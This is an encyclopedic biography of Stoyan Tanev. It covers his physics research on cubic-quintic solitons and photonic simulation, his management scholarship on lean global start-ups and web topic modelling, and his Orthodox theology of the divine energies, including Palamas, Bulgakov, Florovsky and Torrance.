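# Stoyan Tanev: physicist, innovation management scholar and Orthodox theologian

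## How did a physicist from Sofia become a business school professor in Ottawa?

Stoyan Tanev (born in Sofia in 1963) is an associate professor of entrepreneurship at Carleton University's Sprott School of Business in Ottawa. He has published in three fields. He trained as a physicist and worked in photonics, which involves generating, guiding and detecting light, as in fibre-optic communication. He now studies and teaches technology innovation management, or how people turn a new technology into a product and then a business. He also holds a doctorate in theology and writes on the Orthodox Christian teaching about divine energies.

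Although Tanev is a business school professor, he has published at least as much in physics and engineering as in management, by a rough subject count. Rankless' *Stoyan Tanev*, which draws on the publication index OpenAlex, lists 71 papers with about a thousand citations. It classes 21 under strategy and management, 15 under atomic and molecular physics and optics, and 14 under electrical and electronic engineering.

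### Physics in Sofia and Paris

Tanev earned a master's degree in physics from Sofia University. His earliest papers include work on plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into charged particles. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists a 1991 article by D. Grozev, A. Shivarova and Tanev on experiments with surface waves in a plasma waveguide, and a 1992 article, with Shivarova and three others, on a cylindrical optical waveguide. A waveguide keeps a wave on its path. Although one article is about plasma and the other about optics, both concern nonlinear waves, which here means waves strong enough to change the material they travel through.

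Tanev received his physics doctorate in 1995, but the sources disagree about which university awarded it. ETSI's *Stoyan Tanev*, a biography from the European telecommunications standards body, names the University Pierre and Marie Curie in Paris, as do Sprott School of Business' *Stoyan Tanev*, his current staff profile, and Everand's *Stoyan Tanev*, a book author's biography. But an article from his own business school, Sprott School of Business' *An academic trifecta of physics, business technology, and theology to help technology* (2019), names Sofia. Technology Innovation Management Review's *Stoyan Tanev*, written while he worked in Denmark, states that the two universities awarded his physics degrees "jointly". A joint doctorate seems most likely, since it would explain why different biographers each named only one university, though a thesis record would be better evidence than any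 of these sources.

He began his academic career as an assistant professor of physics at the Technical University of Sofia, where he specialised in nonlinear optical waves. The biographies give no dates for the post. His best-documented work on the subject appeared in 1996 and 1997.

Nonlinear fibre optics studies what happens in a glass fibre when the light is intense enough to alter the glass. A short pulse contains a range of wavelengths that travel at slightly different speeds, so it spreads out as it travels, an effect called dispersion. An intense pulse also raises the refractive index of the glass, the factor by which glass slows light, and this Kerr effect distorts the pulse in another way. Either effect alone spoils a signal, but the two can cancel, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Solitons in optical fibres* explains, and the pulse then keeps its shape over long distances. Physicists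 call such a pulse a solitary wave or soliton. In 1992 Dianov, in *Optical Solitons in Fibres*, thought that solitons might provide a global communications system within a decade.

Solitary waves, or solitons, can be bright (a pulse of light on a dark background) or dark (a dip in a steady beam). An ordinary fibre's dispersion determines which kind it supports. If the dispersion is "anomalous" (shorter wavelengths travel faster than longer ones), a steady beam is unstable and breaks up into bright solitons (Kivshar and Luther-Davies, 1998). Dark solitons form under the opposite, "normal" dispersion.

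Tanev and the physicist Dimitar Pushkarov took up the case where the light is so strong that the simple Kerr rule fails. The usual description adds one more term to the equation for the pulse:

i ∂A/∂z = (β/2) ∂²A/∂t² − γ|A|²A + δ|A|⁴A

Here A is the height of the pulse's envelope, z is the distance along the fibre and t is the time. The number β sets the dispersion, γ sets the Kerr effect and δ sets the fifth-order effect. In this form of the equation, the fifth-order effect weakens the Kerr effect as the light gets stronger. When δ is zero, the equation is the standard one for a fibre. The task is to find pulse shapes that satisfy the equation and travel unchanged.

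Their 1996 paper in *Optics Communications* reported both bright and dark solitary waves in the anomalous region, where the Kerr effect alone gives only bright ones. It also reported bistability. *Stability criterion for bright solitary waves of the perturbed cubic-quintic Schroedinger equation*, a later study of the same equation, explains that bright pulses are bistable in the sense that two pulses of the same duration can have different peak heights. According to *Bifurcating bright and dark solitary waves of the nearly nonlinear cubic-quintic Schrodinger*, the weaker pulse is a slightly altered version of the ordinary soliton, while the stronger one exists because the nonlinearity levels off. These pulses interested people who hoped to compute with light because they had two possible states at one duration.

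The 1997 paper extended the question to the normal region. Exaly's *Dimitar I Pushkarov publications by year* lists 104 citations for the first paper and 93 for the second, which are good numbers for specialised theory. Physicists still cite the first. *Stabilizing solitons of the cubic-quintic nonlinear Schrödinger equation by frequency-dependent linear gain-loss* (2023) includes it alongside textbooks in its opening references.

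### Simulation software in Ottawa

Tanev moved to Canada for a postdoctoral position at the University of Quebec at Hull, across the river from Ottawa. He then worked as a research scientist for Ottawa start-ups in optical communications, according to Carleton University's *Stoyan Tanev*. He designed software that simulates photonic devices. The university biographies don't name the companies or give the years, though his publications suggest the late 1990s and early 2000s.

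Such software takes the shape of a device, the refractive index of each part and the light going in, and computes where the light goes. An engineer can then try out a switch or a wavelength filter in simulation before anyone makes one. Scarmozzino writes in *BPM is a powerful tool for creating guided-wave optical devices* that the commercial benefits are better designs and a shorter design cycle.

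Tanev, Feng and colleagues (2001) reviewed the main simulation methods in *Advances in the development of simulation tools for integrated optics devices*. The finite-difference time-domain method (FDTD) divides space into a fine grid and time into short steps. At each step it updates the electric and magnetic fields at every grid point using Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. It requires few assumptions about how the light will behave, but it needs a lot of memory. The beam propagation method uses fewer computing resources. It calculates the field from one cross-section of the device to the next, which suits light that mostly travels in one direction. The review also covered a mode solver, a program for finding patterns of light that can travel along a waveguide without changing shape, including "leaky" ones that lose light on the way. Tanev and his co-authors ran the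 methods on examples such as waveguide gratings and found the results consistent and complementary.

By January 2004 he was managing the photonics and biophotonics programmes at Vitesse Re-Skilling Canada in Ottawa. He had also found a new use for the software. *Simulation tools solve light-scattering problems from biological cells* (Laser Focus World, 2004), which he wrote with Wenbo Sun, Richard Zhang and Andrew Ridsdale, applied FDTD to living cells. Doctors would like to diagnose disease by shining light on tissue instead of cutting out a sample, which requires knowing how a cell's shape and contents affect the light it scatters. This is hard to calculate by hand because cells are irregular and many of their parts are about as small as a wavelength of light.

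The four authors examined how much the shape of the cell and absorption of light by the surrounding material matter. They compared two-dimensional models of a round cell, 8 micrometres in radius, and an elliptical cell of the same area, with semi-axes of 10 and 6.4 micrometres. The field close to the cell differed visibly between the two. To test absorption, they modelled a small sphere with a nucleus in three dimensions, lit it at a wavelength of 900 nanometres, and gave the surroundings three levels of absorption, beginning with none. Stronger absorption raised the normalised intensity of the light scattered at wide angles, so studying a cell in isolation can miss some effects of its surroundings.

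The absorption result is better supported than the shape result because the authors checked their three-dimensional program against an independent analytical calculation and the curves matched. However, they used a sphere only 2 micrometres in radius to keep the computation manageable. They showed that shape made a difference to the field near the cell, and argued from this that an instrument farther away would also detect a difference.

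### From photonics to technology management

Working for start-ups also gave Tanev his reason for leaving full-time physics. According to a 2019 account by the Sprott School of Business, he wanted to understand the business side of the companies he worked for: how a new idea becomes a business, and what determines a product's value to a customer. He enrolled in Carleton's Technology Innovation Management (TIM) programme, which the engineering faculty and the business school run together, and earned a Master of Engineering in 2005. He joined the programme as an assistant professor a year later.

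Tanev therefore changed careers by taking an engineering degree at a university in the city where he already worked, and he continued to work in photonics. *A New 3D Simulation Method for the Construction of Optical Phase Contrast* (Tanev, Pond and colleagues, 2008) went well beyond the 2004 article. Two of his three co-authors worked for Lumerical Solutions, a Vancouver maker of simulation software, and the third, Valery Tuchin, was a specialist in biomedical optics in Saratov, Russia.

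They asked whether a simulation could produce the image that a phase contrast microscope would show of a cell with gold particles inside. Gold particles tens of nanometres across scatter light very strongly at their resonant wavelength, so researchers can use them as markers. A living cell is nearly transparent, but it delays the light passing through it. The microscope makes that delay visible by combining the light the cell has diffracted with a reference beam that has gone straight through.

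Tanev and his colleagues built the picture in stages. They modelled a cell 5 micrometres in radius, with a membrane and a nucleus, and placed 42 gold particles, each 50 nanometres wide, in a cluster on the side away from the nucleus. They set the refractive index of the cell's fluid equal to that of the liquid outside, which removes the visual clutter of the cell body. The microscope lights its specimen with a ring of light, and they approximated the ring with eight FDTD runs: four directions, each with two polarisations. For each run they computed the field just behind the cell, projected it to a distance, and applied a magnification of ten and the cut-off of a real lens. Finally they added the two beams:

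I = |D + aR·exp(iΨ)|²

I is the brightness at a point in the image, D is the diffracted beam and R is the reference beam. TheEM-free symbols a and Ψ set the reference beam's relative strength and phase shift, and a microscopist can adjust both. The full calculation does this for each of the three components of the field and adds the results. The model needed about 120 gigabytes of memory, so the group used a Canadian research computing network.

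The cluster showed up clearly at both wavelengths. At the resonant one, 543 nanometres, its contrast was about 2.24 times as high as at 676.4 nanometres, and almost 25 times as high as the background without gold. Those figures hold for a single phase setting, Ψ. When they varied Ψ, the gain from resonance ranged from nothing to a factor of 3.6. Their model of a single gold particle agreed closely with the standard theory for small spheres. They did not compare their pictures of the whole cell with photographs from a real microscope, and because they used only one cluster, they could not show how contrast depends on the number of particles.

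*Simulation techniques enhance cellular nanobioimaging*, a short account of the same research for the optics society SPIE, appeared when he was partway between professions. It lists his interests as modelling light in biology at very small scales and the use of open innovation (roughly, developing products with people outside the firm) in emerging technologies.

In 2009 he became an associate professor in the Department of Technology and Innovation at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense, where he spent eight years and studied start-ups that enter foreign markets early. Meanwhile, Carleton kept him on as an adjunct, first in systems and computer engineering and later at Sprott. He returned to Ottawa full time in 2017 and edited a journal in his field from 2019 to 2022.

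### The theology degrees

Tanev studied theology alongside these jobs. He has a master's degree in it from the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec, but his biographies give no year. On 5 April 2008 he presented a paper at a Sherbrooke colloquium on the divine energies, held in Montreal. The paper became Tanev (2009), in *Essence and Energy*. The journal biography from his Danish years lists the Sherbrooke degree but no theology doctorate, so he had probably finished the master's by 2012 and could have done so several years earlier.

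Tanev completed his doctorate at Sofia University's Faculty of Theology in 2012, as an external scholar, while he held his post in Odense. His dissertation, *Богословието на божиите енергии*, concerns the divine energies in twentieth-century Orthodox thought. The Bulgarian library record for its printed summary, Tanev (2012), *Богословието на божиите енергии в православната мисъл на ХХ век Автореферат*, is also the source for his year of birth. The byline of Tanev (2013), *The Concept of Energy in T. F. Torrance and in Orthodox Theology*, lists him as both an associate professor of technology in Odense and an adjunct professor of theology in Sofia.

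### Present posts

Tanev is an associate professor at Carleton, but it is less clear whether he still runs the TIM programme. Carleton University's *Stoyan Tanev* (2024), posted in March 2024 and revised that July, lists him as the programme's director. His Sprott profile, as of November 2026, describes him only as "associated with" the programme. The newer wording suggests that he has given up the directorship, but the profile may have left out a title he still holds, and neither page mentions a handover. The Sprott profile lists his current research topic as the business prospects of quantum technologies, on which he also runs a seminar for physicists and business people.

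He also has adjunct posts in theology. Analogia's *Stoyan Tanev*, the author page of a theological journal, listed two in May 2026, at Saint Paul University in Ottawa and at Sofia's Faculty of Theology. The evidence for a third adjunct post, at the University of Southern Denmark, is older and comes from the Carleton page of July 2024. Tanev also supervises research students in theology. *Continual Repentance as a Hermeneutical Tool* (Lamantia, 2024), a doctoral thesis he supervised, is about the Byzantine monk Symeon the New Theologian.

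## What has he contributed to the study of technology start-ups?

Tanev's main idea in management research is the lean global start-up, a young firm that tests and revises its business model while entering foreign markets from the beginning. He and his co-authors combined two existing ideas, the "born global" firm, which business scholars had written about since the 1990s, and the lean start-up method, which came from the entrepreneurs Steve Blank and Eric Ries. They argued that a firm combining the two is a new type of firm. Tanev also works on the more practical problem of how a start-up can find out what its competitors offer and explain why its own product is worth buying.

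### Born-global firms and lean start-ups

A born-global firm sells abroad from its founding or soon after, whereas the traditional advice is to grow at home first and export later. Tanev (2017), in *Is There a Lean Future for Global Startups?*, goes through the reasons for selling abroad early, most of which he takes from a 1995 paper by Oviatt and colleagues. The home market may be too small to pay back the cost of research, and money or specialist staff may be easier to find abroad. A firm that waits may also find it hard to change a product and routines built around domestic customers.

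The lean start-up method addresses another danger, building a product nobody wants. The founders write down their guesses about the customer and the business as hypotheses that could turn out to be false. They then build a "minimum viable product", with just enough features to show early customers, and revise the product or the business model based on what they learn. A major change of direction is called a "pivot". Blank calls such a start-up a temporary organisation because its job is to search for a business model. The company that later runs on that model will need different staff, customers and goals.

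Rasmussen and Tanev (2015), in *The Emergence of the Lean Global Startup*, noted that the born-global and lean start-up literatures described firms with similar problems but from different points in time. Born-global researchers mostly looked back at firms already established abroad, while lean start-up writers looked forward from the founding but said little about foreign markets. As a result, neither literature alone fully addressed the problems of a founder who had a prototype but no customers.

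They join the two using "crossing the chasm", Geoffrey Moore's phrase for the jump from a few enthusiastic early buyers to the first substantial market. If that market is in another country, crossing the chasm and going global are the same step, and the founder can plan both with the same experiments. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because a founder can use it to decide what to test. Zijdemans and Tanev (2014) had laid the groundwork by reviewing 32 journal articles and treating early entry into foreign markets as an innovation in its own right.

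### Lean-to-global and lean-and-global

Lean global start-ups come in two types. A lean-to-global start-up begins as an ordinary lean start-up and then quickly expands abroad. A lean-and-global start-up works across borders from the start, so testing its product and expanding abroad are a single activity.

A hypothetical Danish start-up with a sensor that detects falls in care homes could take either path. On the lean-to-global path, it would test prototypes in Danish care homes until it had a product and a price that worked, then move fast into Germany and Japan. On the lean-and-global path, it would target Japanese care homes from the first prototype and run trials in Denmark mainly to learn. Denmark has about six million people, and Rasmussen and Tanev quote Blank's rule of thumb that a start-up with large ambitions typically needs a home population of over 100 million, and otherwise has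 to be born global.

It's less clear how much foreign business makes a start-up "global". Oviatt and McDougall, who introduced the term "global startup" in 1994, required a firm to coordinate many activities across many countries. Tanev doubts that many firms could do this when they are founded. He would accept a start-up that operates in two distant places at once, for example on two continents. His looser rule fits real start-ups better, but it is so broad that a firm with only two founders, one in Ottawa and one in Bangalore, might qualify.

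Nicole Coviello, a scholar of international entrepreneurship, doesn't think the lean global start-up is a new type of firm. When Tanev interviewed her in 2017, she told him that lean is "a way of operating" and that researchers should study how it influences young firms as they go abroad. Tanev largely accepts her criticisms of the born-global literature, but he replies that a lean start-up is more than the early stage of any start-up. The usual technology start-up develops its product first and then looks for a market, while a lean one sets out to develop its business model. Since some global start-ups are not lean, he thinks the lean ones deserve their own category.

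Coviello's argument seems stronger. She could accept that only some global start-ups use the lean method and still call it a method. To show that lean global start-ups are a separate type, Tanev would need evidence that they grow or fail in recognisably different ways from other global start-ups. But the two agree on a point that arguably matters more for research: scholars should study these firms while they are still new. Otherwise they see only the firms that succeeded.

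### The evidence on lean global start-ups

Tanev and colleagues first presented the idea at the 2014 conference of the International Society for Professional Innovation Management (ISPIM), which nominated the paper for a best-paper award. The full version, *Lean and global technology start-ups* (Tanev, Stavnsager Rasmussen and colleagues, 2015), appeared in the *International Journal of Innovation Management*. According to Carleton University's *An academic trifecta of physics, business technology, and theology* (2019), the research found that both types of start-up had significant trouble with the complexity, uncertainty and risk of innovating globally.

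That finding is believable but modest, because most start-ups could report something similar. Tanev later cited the 2015 study as one of several with examples of the two patterns. A handful of examples is enough to show that both patterns exist, but not how common each is or whether lean methods help a firm survive abroad. To find that out, researchers would need a much larger sample, chosen without regard to success, and a comparison group of start-ups that went global without the lean method.

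Other researchers have gone a little further. Neubert (2017), in *Lean Internationalization*, interviewed founders of high-tech start-ups in several countries and concluded that lean market development significantly speeds up expansion abroad. However, founders are not neutral judges of their own methods, and good management may explain both the leanness and the speed. Rasmussen and Petersen (2017) followed up the lean global start-up papers with short case studies from a Danish cluster of welfare technology firms, and observed that innovation and internationalisation share some processes.

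Much of this discussion took place in the *Technology Innovation Management Review*. Tanev guest-edited its May 2017 issue on the theme "Lean and Global" (*From the Editor-in-Chief*, 2017). The issue included his own article, Neubert's study and the interview in which Coviello disagreed with him. He was the journal's editor-in-chief from 2019 to 2022, according to the Sprott School of Business.

### Value propositions and topic modelling

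Much of what a lean start-up tests is its value proposition, the firm's statement of what its product is worth to a customer and why. In *Topic Modelling of Management Research Assertions to Develop Insights*, Tanev, Keen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to investors and suppliers as well as customers. They argue that a new company makes separate promises to each group and has to make them fit together. They cite a suggestion by Wouters and colleagues that a start-up selling to other businesses needs at least two value propositions, one for the product itself and one explaining what the buyer gains by supporting such a young supplier.

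Tanev also thinks that innovators often have to invent the language for describing a product's less tangible benefits, and he has a similar interest in his theology. Firms put a lot of this language on their websites, so his group compares what competing firms offer using topic modelling, which automatically finds themes in a large collection of texts.

Software first collects the text of every page it can reach on each firm's site and builds a table of how often each word appears on each page. An algorithm then groups words that tend to occur on the same pages, which might put "glucose", "insulin" and "monitor" together. The researcher reads each group as a theme and labels it, in this case "diabetes". Each page carries the name of the firm it came from, so the researcher can see which firms use a theme's words most and place them together on a map of the market.

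Tanev's papers use two kinds of algorithm. Factor analysis uses linear algebra to find a small number of underlying factors that account for words rising and falling together. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most popular method, uses probability and treats each text as a mixture of topics:

p(w | d) = Σₖ p(w | k) · p(k | d)

The left side is the chance that a word picked from document d is w. On the right, p(k | d) is the share of topic k in that document, and p(w | k) is the chance of w within that topic. The algorithm takes only the words as input and estimates the topics and shares that would best explain them. With LDA, the researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance.

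In 2018 Tanev and three co-authors tried the approach on about 140 Canadian photonics companies, in the industry where he had once worked. Aweisi, Arora and colleagues (2021) later applied it to digital health and reported more detailed results in *Using Web Text Analytics to Categorize the Business Focus*. They started from a published list of the top 100 digital health companies and could collect text from 92 of them, nearly 5,000 web pages in all. Factor analysis produced 23 topics that passed their threshold for coherence, a measure of how closely a topic's words are related in meaning.

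They then counted how often each topic's words appeared per 10,000 words of each company's website text. Five companies scored above 120 on genetics, including 23andMe and Dante Labs, and the rest scored much lower. Five stood out in the same way for diabetes, three for blood pressure and only one, EyeQue, for vision. Ten companies passed 120 on remote health care, but many others also used its words fairly often. No company reached 120 on the response to Covid, although many mentioned it. Aweisi and colleagues took a topic to be a line of business if a few companies scored far above the rest, and a shared concern if its words were spread across many companies. This gave them 15 application areas and 8 common themes.

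The distinction between peaks and murmur is a good idea, and it could help a founder who has no time to read 5,000 pages. It is harder to apply to artificial intelligence, where two companies passed the threshold and several more came close, because AI can be a firm's main business or just a component of its product. Tanev and his co-authors listed AI as an application area but acknowledged that it could be read either way. They also chose the threshold of 120 to give a manageable number of companies, so a firm just below it isn't necessarily in a different business.

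Aweisi and colleagues confirmed the results by looking at the companies' websites, which were also the source of the data. This can catch a mistake by the algorithm, but not a misleading website. A site shows what a firm wants potential customers to believe, not whether the product works, whether anyone buys it or what the firm is developing in private. A company may also drop a line of business without updating the page. The article appeared in the *Technology Innovation Management Review* while Tanev was its editor, so its publication there is weaker independent support than publication in an outside journal would be.

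In the 2024 paper, Tanev, Keen and their two co-authors applied topic modelling to management advice instead of websites. They found 84 journal articles on value propositions and chose 14 as their main source. From these 14 and a few others, they drew up 182 statements about what a new company should do. They used LDA to sort the statements into seven topics, including foreign market entry, customer base and company image. They then judged which of the recommended activities AI could improve, and found the most under customer base.

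They also measured how similar the topics were in wording and drew a diagram of the links. They interpreted it as a positive loop in which continuous improvement strengthens the firm's other activities, which in turn help it gain customers. Similar wording shows that people discuss two activities together, but it isn't evidence that one causes the other. The researchers do warn against taking the links "in absolute terms". The seven topics work better as an organised checklist for founders, although the four of them worded the 182 statements themselves and so had some influence on which words would cluster.

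### Language models and quantum technologies

Tanev's latest research uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to assess how far new quantum technologies, including computing, sensing and communications, could disrupt existing industries. According to the Sprott School of Business, the aim is to develop methods for competitive intelligence and foresight that "distinguish documented evidence from unverified claims". This addresses the main weakness of the website studies. A topic model counts words, so a sentence about a machine's measured error rate can look much like one promising to transform drug discovery. A language model can process the whole sentence, and a researcher can instruct it to label the statement and identify its source.

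The methods use questions drawn from management theory on disruptive innovation, architectural innovation and value propositions. The theory of disruptive innovation explains how a product that looks inferior at first, but is cheaper or simpler, can displace established ones. In architectural innovation, the parts of a product stay much the same but fit together in a new way. So the researcher might ask the model whom a quantum sensor would serve, what it would replace, and which of the answers rest on published measurements.

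The school's profile mentions a comparison of competing technologies but gives no results, so it's too early to judge how well this works. The obvious worry is that a language model can invent a source or misread a real one, which would defeat the purpose. A reasonable first test would be to compare its labels with those of physicists. Its predictions are harder to test, because if researchers give it old documents about a technology whose fate they know, the model may have learned the outcome in training.

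Tanev also brings physicists and business people together in person. Carleton University's *Quantum Technology Workshops* lists three events run by the TIM programme: one on entrepreneurship in November 2024, one on adopting "quantum safe" technologies in May 2025, and one on business opportunities in February 2026. A regular seminar followed on 24 March 2026, with Tanev among the moderators. According to Carleton's *Quantum for Business Seminar*, one objective is to challenge quantum experts to explain the value of their technologies to business people, which applies his research on value propositions.

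The series was still running in the autumn. Carleton University's *Quantum Business Seminars* announced a talk for 29 September by Madhavi Mantha of PINQ², a Canadian computing platform, on how to decide which uses of quantum computing are worth pursuing. She suggested looking first for cases where a company already accepts an approximate answer because it cannot get the exact one.

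## What does he argue about the divine energies?

Most of Tanev's theology concerns the essence-energies distinction, an Orthodox teaching that people cannot know God's essence but can know his energies and share in them. Tanev has traced how twentieth-century theologians recovered the distinction, and has defended it against one theologian who rejected it and another who tried to reconcile it with a rival view. Schneider notes in *Divine Energies* that most Orthodox theologians today regard the distinction as central, so Tanev is defending the majority position in his own church.

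"Essence" (Greek *ousia*) means what God is in himself. "Energy" (*energeia*) means his activity, such as creating, giving life or forgiving, not a force or a measurable quantity. Basil of Caesarea, a fourth-century bishop, wrote that God's energies come down to us while his essence stays out of reach. Christians can truthfully call God wise and good because he acts wisely and well, but no list of such words defines him. Tanev uses "apophaticism" for the view that true statements about God are necessary but never fully express what people know of him by experience.

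The energies are uncreated, which means they are God himself acting rather than something he made, such as the sun. A rough human parallel is a mother teaching her son to read. The boy knows her through what she does, and she is really present in the teaching, but he doesn't become her or learn everything about her. Orthodox theologians also distinguish both essence and energy from the three persons of the Trinity (Father, Son and Holy Spirit), who share one essence and one energy.

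The distinction matters most for deification, the Orthodox belief that salvation means sharing in God's own life. If people shared in God's essence, they would become gods by nature, but if they shared only in something God had created, they would not be sharing in God. The energies avoid both problems because they are fully God and yet people can receive them.

### Palamas and the light on Mount Tabor

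Gregory Palamas (1296–1357), a Byzantine monk and later a bishop, defended the distinction in a dispute about prayer. Monks on Mount Athos known as hesychasts, from the Greek for "stillness", repeated a short prayer to Jesus for long periods, and some reported seeing a divine light. They believed it was the light of the Transfiguration, the Gospel episode in which Christ's face shines before three disciples on a mountain, traditionally identified as Mount Tabor.

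If the light the apostles saw was created, they saw a sign of God but not God. But if it was uncreated, it's hard to understand how human eyes could see it.

Barlaam the Calabrian, Palamas's opponent in a wider dispute about knowledge of God, said the glory that prophets and apostles saw was created. He held that it came into existence for each occasion and then passed away, and that it raised their minds towards God by symbolising him.

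Palamas replied that if the light had been ordinary, animals and everyone nearby would have seen it, since it was brighter than the sun. He concluded that it was not, strictly speaking, an object of the senses, and that it was eternal because it was the glory of God. The apostles could see it because the Holy Spirit had transformed their sight. Christ did not change on the mountain but let them see what he already was. Palamas argued that the light they saw must be divine energy and not Christ's essence, because people receive the light in different degrees and the essence has no degrees.

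The argument about the animals is weak. The Gospels don't say what anyone lower down the mountain saw. And a light that ordinary eyes can't see isn't necessarily eternal, since Christians generally believe that angels are invisible but created. Palamas's conclusion rests on his belief that the light was God's own glory. His account of the apostles' transformed sight is more useful, because it explains how they could see something uncreated without treating it as a physical object.

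Between 1341 and 1368, councils in Constantinople endorsed the distinction. Tomoioagă, in *The vision of divine light in Saint Gregory Palamas's theology*, cites Bishop Kallistos Ware's view that these councils matter to the Orthodox almost as much as the ecumenical ones. Tanev quotes the Russian theologian Georges Florovsky, who held that the councils' decision binds Orthodox theologians. Their endorsement carries much more weight with an Orthodox opponent than with a Protestant one.

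Western critics have mainly objected that the distinction divides God. Christians in both East and West traditionally hold that God is simple, meaning he has no parts, and the Catholic scholar Sébastien Guichardan complained in 1933 that Palamas's God was one but not simple. Palamas's answer was that God is wholly present in every energy and that no energy exists on its own. Schneider reports that scholars still disagree about whether he meant a real distinction in God or one that the human mind draws with some basis in God. Tanev adopts Florovsky's formula that God's acts in the world are God himself, which "precludes separation but does not abolish distinction", but this formula doesn't specify what kind of distinction remains.

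### The Sofia doctorate

In 2009 Tanev wrote that the way to settle the disputes was to write a comprehensive history of the distinction, from its biblical and philosophical roots to Palamas and beyond. His Sofia doctorate covers the twentieth-century part of that history. The printed summary, *Богословието на божиите енергии*, describes historical, dogmatic and empirical components, which seem to correspond to the three chapters. The empirical component compares how theologians and physicists have used the concept of energy, so "empirical" here refers to case studies, not experiments.

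The historical chapter is about Sergius Bulgakov (1871–1944), a Russian priest and theologian whose teaching on Sophia, the Wisdom of God, caused a long controversy among Russian exiles. The Church Fathers mostly identified Wisdom with Christ. According to ROCOR Studies' *Georges Florovsky and the Sophiological Controversy* (2019), Bulgakov and others made Sophia a "quasi-personal entity" that links God and the world, and never clearly defined it.

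Bulgakov was trying to explain how a God who lacks nothing can be connected to a world at all. *Contemporary Orthodox Theology* describes his view more sympathetically. In its account, Sophia is God's own being as he reveals it, and what God is includes his relation to creation, so the world is not an afterthought. But if a relation to the world is part of what God is, it's hard to see how he could have chosen not to make one, and Christians traditionally teach that he created it freely and out of nothing.

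Tanev argues in *Energeia vs Sophia* (2011) that creation out of nothing was the real stumbling block between Bulgakov and Florovsky, more than the meaning of Sophia. Florovsky (1893–1979) respected Bulgakov but thought his system foreign to the Fathers. His own reasoning, which he found in the fourth-century bishop Athanasius, runs roughly as follows:

1. The Father begets the Son by nature, so God could not exist without the Son.
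2. God creates the world by will, so he could exist without the world.
3. If being and acting were the same thing in God, begetting and creating would be the same too, and the world would be as necessary as the Son.
4. So there is a distinction in God himself between what he is and what he wills and does.

Florovsky identified this with Palamas's distinction between essence and energies. It's a good argument for anyone who accepts the first two premises, as nearly all traditional Christians do. A critic could accept them and still deny the third, for example by arguing that the whole difference lies in the creature's dependence on God and requires no distinction within God.

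Tanev argues that Florovsky's early writings set the main direction of Orthodox theology for the rest of the twentieth century. He points to letters that Florovsky wrote to Bulgakov as early as 1925, and to the essay *Creature and Creaturehood*, which he dates to 1927. He also argues that Russian theologians in Paris revived the teaching on the divine energies for theological reasons, and rejects the suggestion that they did so mainly to justify their place in a non-Orthodox culture.

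The dates support Tanev on Florovsky's priority, since Florovsky was working on the question before the Catholic scholar Martin Jugie published his long critique of Palamas in 1932. Schneider treats that critique as a major stimulus to the revival. Florovsky's influence is harder to establish, because private letters can't have guided many readers and other scholars give the leading role to other people. Pino, reviewing *Gregory Palamas and the Making of Palamism in the Modern Age*, credits Vladimir Lossky and John Meyendorff above all with making Palamas a central figure. To show that Florovsky determined the revival's direction, Tanev would need to trace what Lossky and Meyendorff took from him.

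Bulgakov also used the distinction himself. In 1912 a controversy broke out over monks on Mount Athos who held that the name of God is God, and Bulgakov later drew on the divine energies to defend them. Tanev acknowledges that this controversy began the rediscovery of Palamas, and he reads Bulgakov's system as an attempt to develop Palamas's theology through Sophia. But he thinks Bulgakov contributed mainly by provoking a better answer from his critics, and that some of Bulgakov's recent admirers are too uncritical. Lytvynenko, in *Sergey Bulgakov and Georges Florovsky*, agrees at least that the two men had vastly different theologies despite their shared vocabulary.

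The dogmatic chapter compares three later theologians. Dumitru Staniloae, a Romanian, and John Romanides, a Greek-born American, built the energies into their systems, while the Greek bishop John Zizioulas tried to show that Orthodox theology doesn't depend on them. Tanev concludes that Zizioulas ends up with a narrower understanding of the Church.

Zizioulas feared that too much emphasis on the energies, which all three persons of the Trinity have in common, would make God's presence less personal. For him, the person of the Son unites God and creation, and people are saved by becoming God's adopted children in the Son. First Things' *Divine Energies and Orthodox Soteriology* discusses a reading of Zizioulas by the theologian Papanikolaou, in which God's energies do save people but salvation is ultimately communion between persons. Tanev replies elsewhere that persons always relate to each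 other through their activity, so there is no need to choose between persons and energies. This seems right, although it leaves open which of the two a theologian should start from. *Teologikon 2* lists an article by Tanev on the idea of the person in Zizioulas and Staniloae.

### The 2017 book

Tanev developed this research into a book, *Energy in Orthodox Theology and Physics* (2017). It keeps the dispute between Bulgakov and Florovsky and the comparison with physics, and it also discusses Meyendorff, the Greek philosopher Christos Yannaras and the Scottish theologian Thomas F. Torrance. As the subtitle, *From Controversy to Encounter*, suggests, the disputes among theologians lead up to the comparison with physics. Tanev makes the same theological argument as in his thesis, that Orthodox theologians recovered the concept of the divine energies for good doctrinal reasons and should keep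 it.

Independent reviews of *Energy in Orthodox Theology and Physics* are hard to find. The publisher's page carries five warm endorsements, but publishers select these to sell books. Tanev had also thanked three of the five endorsers, David Bradshaw, Georgi Kapriev and Maxym Lysack, for supporting his 2009 research, and Bradshaw wrote the book's foreword. Schneider, a specialist, includes the book in the further reading for his encyclopedia article, which is better evidence of its standing, though it doesn't show whether he agrees with it.

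### Why Torrance did not adopt the distinction

Torrance (1913–2007) belonged to the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin. He admired the Greek Fathers, and many Orthodox theologians have read him with sympathy, so it's surprising that he rejected one of their main teachings. Tanev tries to explain why in his 2013 article.

Torrance began from the Nicene Creed's statement that the Son is of one being with the Father. He concluded that in Jesus people meet God as he really is, and that what God does can't be detached from what God is, because his activity is part of his being. Torrance believed that Athanasius had understood this, and that Basil and his brother Gregory of Nyssa had endangered it by limiting human knowledge of God to the energies. People would then know only "mediating forces" that come from God, and could not come to know what he eternally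 is from what he has done in history.

This is a serious worry, since a Christian who believes God is loving because Jesus was loving needs to know that there isn't a different God behind Jesus.

Tanev replies that the energies are God himself, not intermediaries, so a person who knows them knows God. He adds that Torrance misread Athanasius, pointing out that Torrance cites an essay on Athanasius in which Florovsky takes care to distinguish God's being from God's action. Tanev also warns that if theologians stress the unity of the two too much, readers may conclude that God acts by necessity and in the same way towards everyone. In Florovsky's account, by contrast, God freely shows himself to each person differently.

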